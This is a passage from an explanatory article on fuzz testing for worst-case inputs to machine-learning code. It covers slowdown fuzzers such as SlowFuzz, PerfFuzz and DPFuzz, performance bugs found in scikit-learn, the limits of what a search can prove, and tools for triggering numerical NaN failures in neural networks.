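# Fuzz testing for worst-case inputs to training algorithms and neural networks, and what it can guarantee

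## What fuzz testing is and what counts as a worst case

Fuzz testing, or fuzzing, is a way of testing software automatically. A tool called a fuzzer runs a program on many altered inputs, records what happens and uses the results to choose what to alter next. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (Manès, Han and colleagues, 2018) traces the word to a 1990 paper by Miller and colleagues, whose "fuzz" program fed streams of random characters to other software. Fuzzing is still used mainly to find security flaws, and companies such as Google, Microsoft and Adobe fuzz their own products before attackers do. Since the late 2010s, researchers have also used it in machine learning to find data and settings that make training slow or unstable, inputs that make a neural network give wrong outputs or use more computation, and situations in which a vehicle or robot controlled by a network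 breaks a safety requirement.

All of these search for a worst-case input, meaning an allowed input that scores worst on a chosen measure or violates a requirement by the most. Fuzzing is good at finding bad inputs. It is harder to determine how much it reveals about untried inputs, and that depends on how the search works.

### The fuzzing loop

Most modern fuzzers follow one procedure, which Klees, Ruef and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, set out in a few lines of pseudocode:

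1. Start from a collection of seeds. For a graphics library these might be a few small image files.
2. Choose one seed from the collection.
3. Mutate it, that is, make a small change to it.
4. Run the program on the mutated input and record what happens.
5. If the run showed something new, add the mutated input to the collection, where it can serve as a seed itself. Otherwise discard it.
6. Go back to step 2, until the fuzzer reaches its goal or runs out of time.

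The mutations are crude. *Evaluating Feedback-Driven Black-Box Processes via Stochastic Modeling and Simulation* (2026) lists the usual ones for single bits: flip a bit, delete it, insert a random value before it, overwrite it, or do arithmetic on it. Step 5 makes the method powerful because the fuzzer can build on any change it keeps.

What counts as "new" depends on what the fuzzer can observe. A black-box fuzzer observes only the program's outward behaviour, such as whether it crashed. A white-box fuzzer analyses the program's logic in detail, which takes a lot of computing time. A grey-box fuzzer collects some information from inside each run without much extra computing time. This is usually code coverage, a record of which parts of the code the input caused to execute. Two familiar grey-box fuzzers are Google's *american fuzzy lop* (AFL) and *libFuzzer*, which is part of the LLVM compiler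 project. Google archived AFL in March 2024, though its successor AFL++ continues the design, and libFuzzer's original developers have moved to another fuzzer and promise only bug fixes. Most of the machine-learning tools are still modelled on AFL and libFuzzer.

A toy program in libFuzzer's documentation shows how coverage helps. The program crashes only if its input begins with the three characters "HI!". A random three-byte string has a one in 256³, or about 16.8 million, chance of matching. But the program checks the characters one after another, so an input that begins with "H" executes a line that no earlier input reached. The fuzzer keeps that input and mutates it until an "I" follows the "H", then does the same for the "!", so it can find the characters one at a time instead of all at once. libFuzzer also uses the values that the program compares, which speeds up the search. In the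 sample run, which started with no seeds, new coverage appeared at the 144th, 157th, 1,345th and 1,696th inputs, and then the program crashed.

The effect also appears in real software. AFL records edges, which are jumps from one block of code to the next. AFL++'s *Technical Details* describes a test on the GNU program `patch` in which blind mutation of a dummy text file reached 265 edges, while mutation guided by AFL's feedback reached 2,597 in a comparable number of execution cycles.

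### The oracle

The fuzzer uses coverage to choose which inputs to keep, and a separate rule, the oracle, to judge whether an outcome is a failure. In AFL and libFuzzer, the standard oracle reports a failure if the program crashes, runs past a time limit or uses too much memory. libFuzzer's default limits are 1,200 seconds and 2,048 megabytes. Testers often add sanitizers, compiler options that make a program stop with an error when it misuses memory, even when the misuse would not have caused a crash.

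A crash is an implicit oracle that works for any program, because no program should crash. An explicit oracle checks something particular to the program, for example that a file is unchanged after compression and decompression. Few people write explicit oracles. Qian, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Metamorphic Fuzz Oracle Enhancement via Large Language Models*, inspected 1,068 fuzz drivers, the small programs that pass a fuzzer's inputs to the code under test, from Google's OSS-Fuzz service for open-source projects. Of these drivers, 63.9% relied on crashes alone, and only 18.9% checked whether the library did its job correctly. Many faults never cause a crash. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) concerns software that breaks the unwritten rules of its own design, and such bugs rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect.

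The oracle is a larger part of the work in machine learning because the tester has to define what counts as a bad outcome. A classifier that mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign does not crash, and neither does a training run that takes ten hours instead of one.

### Training algorithms, networks and controllers

A training algorithm takes a dataset of examples, each an input with its desired output, and produces a model that should also give good outputs for new inputs. It adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the loss, a measure of how wrong the model's outputs are. Before training starts, the user chooses the hyperparameters, such as which solver to use and when to stop. Training might stop after a fixed number of rounds, for instance, or once the improvement falls below a chosen tolerance. In *Worst-Case Convergence Time of ML Algorithms via Extreme Value Theory*, Tizpaz-Niari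 and Sankaranarayanan (2024) call the computation needed to reach the stopping point the convergence time, and they measure it in seconds. It depends on both the data and the hyperparameters, so a test input for a training algorithm is often a dataset paired with a choice of hyperparameters.

A neural network is a model made of many small units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds the products and passes the sum through a simple function, often one that replaces negative values with zero. The result is the neuron's activation for that input. Training adjusts the weights using the gradient, which gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. A tester with access to the weights can also compute the gradient with respect to the input. This indicates which small change to an image or sensor reading would increase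 the loss most, while an ordinary fuzzer chooses changes without this information.

Some networks control a physical system. The network receives the current state, such as a robot's position and speed, and outputs an action. The action changes the state, and the network then receives the new state and acts again. One test is a whole run of this loop, and the input is typically a starting state or a disturbance during the run. For these systems, Tizpaz-Niari and Sankaranarayanan use "convergence time" to mean the time the system takes to reach its goal.

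Code coverage is of little help with neural networks, because a network mostly multiplies matrices and the same lines of code run in the same order for almost any input (Odena and Goodfellow, 2018). Odena and Goodfellow's *TensorFuzz*, an early fuzzer for neural networks, keeps the fuzzing loop but compares activations instead of executed lines. This is one of several ways to measure a network's coverage.

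### Highest cost and lowest margin

Two different quantities go by the name of worst case. Let X be the set of allowed inputs. The cost c(x) is what the program spends on input x: seconds, executed instructions, memory or energy. The worst case is then the solution of a maximisation problem:

C = max c(x) over all x in X

The safety margin m(x) measures how far a run stays from breaking a requirement. It is positive if the run meets the requirement and negative if it violates it. For a braking car, m(x) could be the smallest distance to the obstacle ahead minus the distance the rules demand. For a classifier, it could be the score of the correct answer minus the highest score of any wrong one. Here the worst case solves a minimisation problem:

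M = min m(x) over all x in X

A margin guides the search better than a pass or fail result because it shows how close a passing input came to failing. Any x with m(x) below zero is a counterexample, so someone who only wants to know whether the system can fail can stop there. A search for the largest c(x) has no such stopping point. A user with a time budget B can create one by setting m(x) = B − c(x), but someone who wants to know C itself cannot tell from the search alone when to stop.

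In both problems, the worst case depends heavily on the choice of X. Odena and Goodfellow allow only images of the right size whose pixel values lie in the range of the original data. *SlowFuzz* (Petsios, Zhao and colleagues, 2017), a fuzzer that looks for slow runs, compares inputs of a given size, because longer files usually take longer to process and finding one would not be informative. If X is too broad, its worst case may never occur in use, but a set that is too narrow can leave out the input that matters.

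Searching for slow inputs also requires feedback other than code coverage. An extra pass through a loop adds time but runs no new code, and AFL groups its counts so coarsely that it treats 47 passes and 48 as the same. By default, it also stops runs that take more than about five times as long as normal, because slow inputs delay the search. SlowFuzz therefore counts executed instructions and keeps the inputs that raise the count. Petsios and colleagues tried both kinds of feedback on four widely used versions of the quicksort algorithm. Inputs found using coverage never slowed the sorting by more than 5%, whereas those found using instruction counts slowed it by between 8.7% and a factor of 3.34.

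### A worked example: sorting ten numbers

Insertion sort is simple enough to check by hand. The algorithm goes through a list from left to right and swaps each number with its left neighbour as long as that neighbour is larger. Let c(x) be the number of swaps it makes on the list x. Each swap fixes exactly one wrongly ordered pair, so c(x) equals the number of such pairs in the original list. Ten distinct numbers form 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs, so a list of ten needs at most 45 swaps. Of the 10! = 3,628,800 orderings in the set X, only the one that runs from the largest number down to the smallest needs all 45.

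Random tests will probably miss the worst ordering. An ordering needs 22.5 swaps on average. Ten thousand random orderings have about a 0.3% chance of including the worst one, and the highest swap count among them will typically be about 41. Even a million random orderings have only about a one in four chance of including the worst one.

A fuzzer can search for a worse ordering by exchanging two neighbouring numbers at random and keeping the result only if it needs more swaps. The seed 5, 2, 8, 1, 9, 3, 10, 4, 7, 6 needs 18 swaps. Exchanging the 5 and the 2 lowers the count to 17, so the fuzzer discards the result. Exchanging the 2 and the 8 raises it to 19, so the fuzzer continues from the new ordering. An increase is always possible until the list is fully reversed, because any other list has at least one neighbouring pair in ascending order, and exchanging that pair adds exactly one swap.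 There are nine neighbouring pairs, so a random choice picks an ascending one with probability at least 1/9, and each increase takes at most nine runs on average. The 27 increases from 18 to 45 therefore take at most 243 runs on average.

Most real searches are harder than this example, in which the mutation suits the problem perfectly and every step towards the worst case increases the measured work. SlowFuzz alters bytes without any knowledge of sorting. On insertion sort with 64-byte files, it reached an average of 84.97% of the theoretical maximum slowdown after a million rounds, over 100 attempts. It came much less close to the limit on a hash table, a data structure that slows down when many entries land in the same slot. After about 40 hours, it had produced 20 of these collisions out of a possible 64. A search guided by coverage never produced more than 8.

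### What a search proves

In each of these cases the costliest input found is a lower bound on the true maximum. If T is the set of inputs that the fuzzer has tried, then

max c(x) over T ≤ C and min m(x) over T ≥ M

simply because T is part of X. An ordering that needs 41 swaps proves that C is at least 41, and it would prove this however the tester had come across it. The fuzzer's output is a concrete input that anyone can run again. Petsios and colleagues could say how far short their search fell only because sorting and hash tables have known worst cases. For most training algorithms and networks nobody knows C, and a search that has stopped improving looks the same whether it has reached the maximum or a dead end.

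An input that a fuzzer finds still needs checking. Running time varies with whatever else the machine is doing, which is one reason SlowFuzz counts instructions instead of seconds. The oracle can also report a failure that isn't real. According to GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing*, runs that exceed a fuzzer's time limit often turn out to be false alarms.

A search that finds no failing input does not prove that none exists. Passed tests can support a statistical conclusion under assumptions about how the tester chose them, and a mathematical proof can cover all of X, but both need something beyond the search. Fuzzers sometimes miss bugs because they never reach the code that contains them. In December 2024 a GitHub researcher found 29 new vulnerabilities in the multimedia software GStreamer after seven years of continuous fuzzing, which had reached only about 19%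 of its code. But bugs also survive in code that fuzzers do reach. GitHub gives the example of a web-server function that divides by zero when one field of the request equals 4,312. A fuzzer executed the function 1,910 times without triggering the error.

Google (2014) described two years of continuous fuzzing of the video library FFmpeg, first on 500 processor cores and later on 2,000. In 2026 Anthropic supplied a fix for an FFmpeg vulnerability that had gone unnoticed for 16 years. Automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times, according to Anthropic's account as reported by PiunikaWeb (2026).

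One search method can miss many bugs that another finds. In *Fuzzers vs. AI*, Groß (2026) compared six months of results from two tools that Google regularly runs on V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. BigSleep, which uses a language model to look for bugs, found 45 vulnerabilities, and the fuzzer Fuzzilli found 37. Only 25% of the bugs overlapped. Separate experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023 suggested a potential overlap closer to 60%, which still leaves many flaws that only one of the two methods could find.

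## Searching for data and settings that make training slow

A fuzzer that looks for slow runs chooses which inputs to keep by how much computation they require instead of by their coverage. Researchers developed rules for this choice on sorting routines, file decompressors and other ordinary software. The main tool for machine-learning libraries builds on those rules.

### Cost as feedback

The simplest rule is to keep a mutated input only if it takes more computation than every earlier input. SlowFuzz uses this rule, and Petsios and colleagues illustrate it with a version of quicksort. This version compares all the numbers in a list with the first one, splits the list into smaller and larger numbers, and sorts each part the same way. It is slowest when the list is already in order, because one of the two parts is then always empty. Sorting 8, 5, 3, 7, 9 executes 37 lines of code. If a mutation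 turns the 8 into a 1, the count rises to 52 and SlowFuzz keeps the new list. If another mutation then turns the 3 into a 6, the list is in order and the count reaches 67.

SlowFuzz also records which mutations have slowed the program. Half the time it reuses the kind of change and the position in the input that have most often done so, and otherwise it chooses at random. After a million rounds on OpenBSD's quicksort, this strategy had slowed the sorting by a factor of 3.30, compared with 2.33 for purely random choices.

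A fuzzer's progress can be very uneven, so a short run can miss a severe slowdown. In a test on the compression program bzip2, SlowFuzz built compressed files of at most 250 bytes. For the first hour, each file took about 0.0006 seconds to decompress. Within the next six minutes, a mutation changed a header byte that switches on an obsolete feature, and the time jumped to 0.10 seconds. Later mutations raised it to about 0.2 seconds, roughly 300 times the original.

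SlowFuzz discards any mutation that lowers the total work, even one that could lead to a much slower input. *PerfFuzz* (Lemieux, Padhye and colleagues, 2018) avoids this by keeping, for each edge of the program, the input that runs that edge most often, along with any input that reaches new code. The paper's example is a program that counts how often each word occurs in a text. It stores the words in a hash table, and words in the same slot form a chain that the program has to walk along. The seed is "the quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog", and one mutation replaces the space between "brown" and "fox" with an underscore. The text now has one word fewer, so the total work falls and SlowFuzz would discard the input. But "brown_fox" lands in the same slot as "dog", so the program walks along a chain for the first time. PerfFuzz therefore keeps the input and can mutate it further to make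 the chain longer. Once many words share a slot, the work grows with the square of the number of words.

Lemieux and colleagues ran both tools for six hours, 20 times each, on four C libraries that read images, compressed data and XML files. PerfFuzz's longest runs executed between 1.9 and 24.7 times as many edges as SlowFuzz's, and its most heavily used edge ran 5 to 69 times as often. SlowFuzz tried more inputs in the same time, up to 17.7 times as many. Lemieux and colleagues think that SlowFuzz got stuck at local maxima, inputs for which small changes only reduce the number of edges executed. However, the tools also differ in how they mutate inputs and how many new inputs they make from each parent, so the experiment does not show how much of PerfFuzz's advantage comes from the rule.

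Both tools look for one particular input of limited size, but slow training is usually a problem on datasets far too large to run millions of times. *Singularity* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2018) searches instead for a pattern that can produce slow inputs of any size. A pattern is a small program with a starting value and a rule for extending it. For example, a pattern can start with the list [0] and, at each step, add the list's length plus one to the front and its length to the end. This gives [2, 0, 1], then [4, 2, 0, 1, 3], and so on. The smallest number is always in the middle, which is the worst arrangement for a quicksort that compares everything with the middle number.

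Singularity mutates and recombines input patterns, favouring those that make the program do the most work at a fixed input size. It can then generate larger inputs from the best pattern and fit a curve to show how fast the work grows with input size. In three hours per algorithm, it triggered the known worst growth rate for 16 of 17 textbook algorithms. It missed the last one because the building blocks Wei and colleagues had given it could not express the required pattern. On 27 benchmarks, its average lead over SlowFuzz widened as the input size rose from 64 to 2,048 bytes, although the two did about equally well on half of them. It also found five previously unknown performance bugs in Java libraries, all of which the developers confirmed. Wei and colleagues left bzip2 out of the comparison because its slowdown depends on particular header bits that no repeating pattern produces.

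### DPFuzz and differences between similar inputs

The slowest input doesn't necessarily reveal a bug, since some tasks inherently take a long time. In *Detecting and Understanding Real-World Differential Performance Bugs in Machine Learning Libraries*, Tizpaz-Niari, Černý and Trivedi (2020) note that users usually suspect a performance bug when two similar inputs take very different amounts of time. Their tool, DPFuzz, therefore looks for groups of inputs that require very different amounts of computation at the same size, then tries to explain the difference.

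For a training algorithm, the size |x| of an input can be the number of examples multiplied by the number of features, the quantities that describe each example. Each group S of inputs has a cost curve, which gives the highest cost in the group at each size n:

c_S(n) = max c(x) over all x in S with |x| = n

Ideally, DPFuzz would divide all allowed inputs into groups whose curves lie further apart than a chosen distance. There are far too many possible divisions to check, so it uses the path a run takes through the program as a stand-in. A path is the set of edges that the run executes, regardless of how often. Two runs that differ only in going through a loop five times or seven times therefore have the same path. Changing the solver usually changes the path.

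The search proceeds as follows:

1. Run the seeds and record the path and cost of each. Every path gets its own population of inputs.
2. Fit a curve to the costs in each population. DPFuzz tries a straight line, a|x| + b, and a power curve, a|x|^b.
3. Sort the curves into clusters, that is, groups of similar curves. DPFuzz starts with one cluster and adds more until no two curves in the same cluster differ by more than a set tolerance.
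4. Pick a cluster at random, then a path from that cluster and an input from that path, giving costlier ones a better chance.
5. Mutate the input or mix it with another one, and run the program on the result.
6. Keep the new input if its path is new or if it costs more than the others on its path.
7. Go back to step 4, redoing the clusters at regular intervals. Stop at a set number of steps or once there are enough clearly separate clusters.

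A made-up example shows why DPFuzz compares curves. Suppose inputs of size 100, 200 and 400 take 1, 2 and 4 seconds on one path and 1, 4 and 16 seconds on another. The times are the same at size 100, but the fitted curves, 0.01|x| and 0.0001|x|², predict 100 seconds and 10,000 seconds at size 10,000. These predictions assume that running time keeps growing in the same way beyond the sizes tested.

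DPFuzz clusters paths during the search and picks a cluster before it picks a path. This gives a single path with an unusual running time a much better chance of being explored. A program can have hundreds of paths with nearly the same running time, and a fuzzer that picked from all paths with equal probability would mostly explore those.

After the search, DPFuzz builds two decision trees, each a series of questions that sorts runs into the performance clusters. The first tree uses questions about the input's settings, such as "Is the solver newton-cg?" and "Is the tolerance above zero?", to show which settings separate fast runs from slow ones. The second uses questions about how many times a run executed each function, condition and loop, which helps locate the slowdown in the code. A developer still has to read the code, because a count can rise along with the running time without being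 the cause.

### Results on textbook algorithms

Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues compared DPFuzz with SlowFuzz and PerfFuzz on ten textbook algorithms for sorting, searching, trees, graphs and text. They gave each method 90 minutes per algorithm and five attempts, and reported the best attempt. They measured how slow an input was by the number of lines executed.

On five of the ten algorithms, DPFuzz found an input that executed more lines than any found by the other two fuzzers, and it tied for the most on four. On the tenth, binary search, it reached 529 lines and SlowFuzz reached 530. Its clearest wins were on sequential search, with 72 lines against 60, and on a three-way version of quicksort, with 847 against 801. The other three were narrow, at 1,020 against 1,006, 566 against 561, and 497 against 496. On the algorithms where all three fuzzers reached similar line counts, DPFuzz ran roughly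 half as many inputs as the others, because fitting and clustering the curves takes time. On merge sort, for example, it ran 10.4 million inputs, while the others ran more than 22 million each.

These figures don't show that DPFuzz is much better at finding the maximum, but its main purpose is to find inputs that produce different patterns of performance. It found more distinct performance curves than both PerfFuzz and SlowFuzz on seven algorithms, and more clusters on four. On an optimised insertion sort, it found four clusters, while PerfFuzz found two and SlowFuzz found one.

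Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues rebuilt SlowFuzz and PerfFuzz in Python instead of running the originals, which work on C and C++ programs, and gave both the same mutations as their own tool. They acknowledge that this may have weakened the two rivals, but it also allows a more direct comparison of the rules for keeping and choosing inputs. PerfFuzz's rule found an input that needed more computation than SlowFuzz's on three of the ten algorithms, and one that needed less on five. PerfFuzz's large lead in the tests by Lemieux and colleagues may therefore be partly due to other differences between the tools, or it may appear only on larger programs.

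### Eight parts of scikit-learn

Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues then applied DPFuzz to scikit-learn, a widely used Python library of machine-learning algorithms. They tested eight components of version 0.20.3 and measured slowness by actual running time.

| Component | Search time | Paths | Conclusion in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | about 2 hours | 185 | One bug, since fixed |
| Multilabel dataset generator | 4 hours | 243 | Two bugs, since fixed |
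| Batch generator | 30 minutes | 20 | One bug, since fixed |
| Gaussian process classifier | 4 hours | 173 | Large difference, cause undecided |
| Mini-batch k-means | 4 hours | 325 | Difference judged inherent |
| Random forest regressor | 4 hours | 160 | Large difference, cause undecided |
| Discriminant analysis | 52 minutes | 78 | Only small differences |
| Decision tree classifier | 4 hours | 492 | Only small differences |

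Logistic regression uses a weighted sum of an example's features to predict how likely the example is to belong to a class. DPFuzz executed 78% of the roughly 2,700 lines of code involved and sorted the 185 cost curves into four clusters. Some of the differences were expected, because some of the solvers a user can choose are slower than others. But runs with the solver "newton-cg" fell into two clusters. They were slow if the tolerance was exactly 0 and fast if it was positive, even if it was only 0.000001.

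This solver repeatedly computes the gradient g of the loss and adjusts the model's weights. It stops when the largest component of the gradient, ignoring its sign, is below the tolerance:

max |gᵢ| < tol

When the solver reaches the best weights, every component of the gradient is 0. If the tolerance is also 0, the stopping rule checks whether 0 is less than 0. This is false, so the solver keeps recomputing the gradient and the loss even though nothing is left to improve. DPFuzz had collected 1,673 counts of what happened inside each run, and its decision tree identified the line with this comparison, which the slow runs had executed more than 14 times.

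The developers replaced "less than" with "less than or equal to". The notes for scikit-learn's *Version 0.23*, which came out in May 2020, describe the change as avoiding an unnecessary iteration. The bug is small and affects hardly anyone who leaves the tolerance at a positive value. But a search for the slowest runs can miss bugs like this one, which appeared only as a gap between two clusters that used the same solver, both faster than the slowest of the four. A fuzzer like SlowFuzz would probably have spent its time on the slowest settings. PerfFuzz might have kept a run with zero tolerance, since it tracks every edge, but it would not have compared that run with a fast one that had nearly the same settings. Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues based this argument on their clusters and did not run the rival methods on scikit-learn.

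The dataset generator, scikit-learn's *make_multilabel_classification*, creates artificial examples for testing classifiers. According to its documentation, it draws a random length for each document and draws again if the result is zero. If the user sets the average length to 0, every draw gives zero and the loop never ends. Another loop draws the number of labels for each example. It rejects numbers larger than the number of classes, and zero unless the user allows examples without labels. With zero classes and no such permission, it rejects every number and never ends either. DPFuzz stopped any run that took more than 15 minutes, so these cases showed up as an extremely slow cluster. It also found two settings that made a related generator crash by dividing by zero.

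The batch generator divides a dataset into batches of a chosen size. It accepted fractional sizes, and the number of times its main loop ran was the number of examples divided by the batch size. With 1,000 examples and a batch size of 0.001, the loop would run about a million times.

Only the tolerance bug was a flaw in the calculation. The developers fixed the other three by rejecting the inputs that triggered them. The dataset generator now requires at least one class and an average length of at least 1, and the batch size must be a whole number of at least 1. Such bugs are easy to fix but still worth finding, because users learn much more from an error message than from a frozen program. An ordinary fuzzer with a time limit could also have caught the endless loops that DPFuzz found. It would have had more trouble with the tolerance bug, which only made some runs slower than necessary.

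### Bugs and inherent cost

In the other three components with large differences, it was harder to tell whether the extra time was necessary. Training the Gaussian process classifier took more than ten times as long when the user chose a particular optimiser and more than six restarts. Each restart repeats the optimisation from another starting point to look for a better result, so extra time is expected. The extra time came from SciPy, a separate library, and Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues did not settle whether it was necessary.

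Mini-batch k-means sorts examples into groups by processing small portions of the data at a time. It was slow when the tolerance was 0.5 or less, the setting "init_size" was at least 1, and "max_no_improvement" was above 5.5. Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues judged this slowness to be inherent in the task, which seems reasonable for the settings they found. In the same year, though, the developers fixed two faults in ordinary k-means that appeared when the tolerance was 0. In one, rounding errors could keep the algorithm from detecting that it had finished.

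The random forest regressor is the most instructive case because the question it raised was answered five years later. A random forest combines many decision trees, and a regression tree predicts a number by repeatedly splitting the data in two. To choose a split, the algorithm computes the prediction error for every possible split point. DPFuzz showed that the time this takes could grow with the square of the dataset's size when the user chose the mean absolute error, which measures distances from the median. Users had complained about the slowness since 2017. Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues traced it to the repeated sorting needed to find the median, but they couldn't say whether it was a bug.

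In 2025, a contributor with the username cakedev0 (2025) rewrote the calculation. The old code kept the values on each side of the split in sorted order. With n examples, inserting a value could take up to about n operations, and adding up the errors took about n more. It did this for each of the roughly n possible splits, which gives a total proportional to n². The new code uses a Fenwick tree, a data structure that keeps running totals and can update them in about log n operations. The running totals are sufficient because the sum of the distances from the median m can be written as

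Σ |yᵢ − m| = (H − m·h) + (m·l − L)

where H and h are the sum and the number of values at or above m, and L and l are the sum and the number of values below it. Once the totals are available, computing the error takes the same small number of operations however large the dataset is. The total cost falls to n log n. For a single split on 100,000 examples, the time dropped from about 30 seconds to about 100 milliseconds.

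The first version of this rewrite used a different data structure that was as fast as the Fenwick tree in expectation, but its running time could have grown as n² log n on some inputs. After a discussion, the developers chose the Fenwick tree instead. The change was released in scikit-learn's *Version 1.8* (2025), whose release notes mention training on millions of examples.

DPFuzz correctly identified the setting and the growth rate in 2020, but it could not show that a faster method existed. The tolerance bug was easier to judge because the extra rounds obviously achieved nothing, whereas here someone had to find another way to get the result. Calling a running time inherent often means only that nobody has found a faster method yet, unless there is a proof that no algorithm can be faster.

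### Timing noise

Running time varies between identical runs, which is a particular problem for a fuzzer that keeps only record-breaking inputs. Suppose an input that normally takes 1 millisecond takes 3 because the computer is busy with something else. The fuzzer records 3 milliseconds as the new maximum and later discards an input that really takes 2. When Petsios and colleagues guided SlowFuzz by processor time on OpenBSD's quicksort, the slowdown never exceeded 23%, whereas guiding it by execution counts produced a slowdown by a factor of 3.3.

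Counting executed Python lines avoids most of this timing noise but misses the compiled libraries where much of scikit-learn's calculation takes place. Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues therefore measured time, then reran the inputs on a separate machine that gave more precise readings. They kept other programs from running and averaged several measurements. Rerunning the inputs removes those that only appeared slow, but it can't recover inputs that the fuzzer discarded during the search because of a misleading measurement.

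### Components without visible differences

DPFuzz's clusters differed by fractions of a second for discriminant analysis, which separates classes with straight or curved boundaries, and by less than a tenth of a second for the decision tree classifier. Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues wrote that these small differences made them more confident that both were free of performance bugs.

How much more confident they should be depends on how likely the search was to expose a bug if there was one. Let p be the probability, before the test, that a component contains a performance bug, and d the probability that the search would reveal it. If the search raises no false alarms, the probability of a bug after a search that finds nothing is

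p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

If a bug is initially as likely as not, a search that finds nothing lowers that probability to about 9% if it would reveal nine bugs out of ten, but only to about 47% if it would reveal one in ten. Nobody knows this detection rate, d, for DPFuzz on these components. Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues point out that the search relies on rules of thumb and may miss whole classes of performance. DPFuzz also chooses each input based on earlier results, so its inputs aren't a random sample, and the 492 paths of the decision tree classifier can't be converted into a probability.

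DPFuzz would also have trouble finding some bugs however long it ran. It looks for differences in running time, and a flaw that slows every run by the same factor produces none. The slow median calculation stood out partly because the other error measure was fast. Measuring the gap in seconds can also hide a slowdown that is small only because the test datasets were small. If a step's running time grows with the square of the dataset size and it adds 0.1 seconds for 10,000 examples, it adds 1,000 seconds for a million.

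The values in a dataset can determine whether logistic regression finishes training. According to the release notes for scikit-learn 1.8, its "liblinear" solver used to freeze if the data contained values above 10³⁰. The library now reports an error instead. The notes do not give the date the fault first appeared, so it may not have existed when DPFuzz tested logistic regression. But a search that varies the settings and the size of the dataset would be unlikely to find it without also trying enormous values.

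DPFuzz found no large performance differences among the inputs it tried for discriminant analysis and decision tree classifiers, so it makes sense to look for performance bugs elsewhere first. But this result gives little reason to rely on these classifiers for data of a very different size or kind.

### Testing deep-learning libraries for slowness

More recent fuzzers for machine-learning libraries have mostly looked for crashes and wrong results. In *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) divide silent bugs, which cause no crash, error message or hang, into nine types, including performance degradation. None of the three earlier fuzzers they examined could detect performance degradation, and they see no general oracle for it because how long an operation should take depends on the operation and its input.

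TransFuzz, a tool by Zhang and colleagues, bases its oracles on past bug reports. A language model extracts from a report the conditions that triggered the bug and the check that revealed it. TransFuzz then looks for library functions that do a similar job, and the model writes a test and an oracle for each. Finally, the model reviews the results to filter out false alarms. TransFuzz found 79 previously unknown bugs in the deep-learning libraries PyTorch, TensorFlow and MindSpore. Of these, 48 were crashes. The other 31 were silent bugs, all in PyTorch, and about three-quarters of them had been there for more than three years.

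The method assumes that functions with similar jobs tend to have similar bugs. In a small example from scikit-learn, the developers changed newton-cg's stopping rule in 2020 from "less than" the tolerance to "less than or equal to" it. Five years later, in version 1.8, they made the same correction to two other regression methods, lasso and elastic net. A tool that looked for related code might have suggested this second change in 2020.

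TransFuzz and DPFuzz would probably find different problems. TransFuzz can check a function for a kind of slowdown already reported elsewhere, but it doesn't try to make a run as slow as possible. DPFuzz needs no earlier report. It compares similar inputs, which partly substitutes for the missing oracle, but a person still has to decide whether a difference in performance is a bug.

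## Searching for inputs that make learning code fail numerically

Training can also fail because a number becomes too large or too small for the computer to store, even if the algorithm is mathematically correct. Much machine-learning code uses 32-bit floating-point numbers, which hold about seven significant digits and reach at most about 3.4 × 10³⁸.

### How extreme values break a calculation

A result above the limit overflows and becomes infinity. A positive result below about 10⁻⁴⁵ becomes zero. Dividing a positive number by that zero gives infinity, and taking the zero's logarithm gives minus infinity. Operations with no sensible answer, such as infinity divided by infinity or zero times infinity, return a special value called not-a-number, or NaN.

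This happens easily in softmax, the function that most classifiers use to turn scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the score of class i. In 32-bit arithmetic, exp(x) overflows once x exceeds about 88.7. If the scores are 100, 99 and 98, all three exponentials are infinite and every probability is NaN. Subtracting the largest score from all of them first prevents the overflow, because no exponent is then above zero. The scores become 0, −1 and −2, their exponentials are 1, 0.368 and 0.135, and the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The subtraction doesn't change the exact probabilities, because it divides the top and bottom of the fraction by the same number.

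The next step can still fail, because the loss usually contains the logarithm of each probability. Li, Zhang and colleagues give an example with two classes in *Reliability Assurance for Deep Neural Network Architectures Against Numerical Defects* (2023). The scores are 100.9 and −100.9, so after the subtraction the smaller exponential is exp(−201.8), or about 2 × 10⁻⁸⁸, which the computer rounds to zero. The probabilities are therefore exactly 1 and 0. If the first class is correct, the loss includes the term 0 × log 0, which is zero times minus infinity, so the loss is NaN even though the classifier gives the correct class a probability of 1.

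One NaN can ruin the whole model. Any sum or product that includes it is also NaN, so the gradients usually become NaN. Training subtracts a multiple of the gradient from each weight, so the weights become NaN too, and the model then gives no usable output for any input. The program may still keep training for hours.

### Following the gradient to a failure

Random tests can easily miss numerical failures. In 2018, Odena and Goodfellow used coverage-guided fuzzing to find NaNs in a trained digit classifier where random search found none. Other tools target risky operations directly. DEBAR calculates the range of values each operation could receive and flags the operation if that range includes an invalid value, such as zero for a logarithm. GRIST uses the gradient to change the model's inputs and weights until the operation receives an invalid value.

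Li and colleagues combined and extended these two methods in RANUM, which they tested on 63 network designs with 79 known numerical defects. By starting from random values, RANUM triggered the failures about 17 times faster than GRIST and succeeded 100% of the time, compared with 97% for GRIST.

A failure is less worrying if it requires weights that training would never produce. RANUM therefore also looks for a training example that leads to the failing weights. In the two-class case, the weights start at −0.1 and 0.1. One training step on the input (5.635, −5.635), with a learning rate of 1, changes them to about 5 and −5. The input (10, −10) then makes the logarithm fail. RANUM found such pairs of training example and input about 93% of the time.

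Both GRIST and RANUM need someone to write down which values make an operation fail, and they detect only infinity and NaN.

### Soft assertions

Programmers often put an assertion before a risky operation, such as a check that a divisor isn't zero. For exp, the assertion checks that every number is below 88.72. Such checks are much harder to write for operations on whole matrices. Sharmin, Zahid and colleagues compiled a database of 61 numerically unstable functions for *Automatically Detecting Numerical Instability in Machine Learning Applications via Soft Assertions* (2025), but could work out the failing inputs by hand for only 11. Their tool, the Soft Assertion Fuzzer, learns the failure conditions instead.

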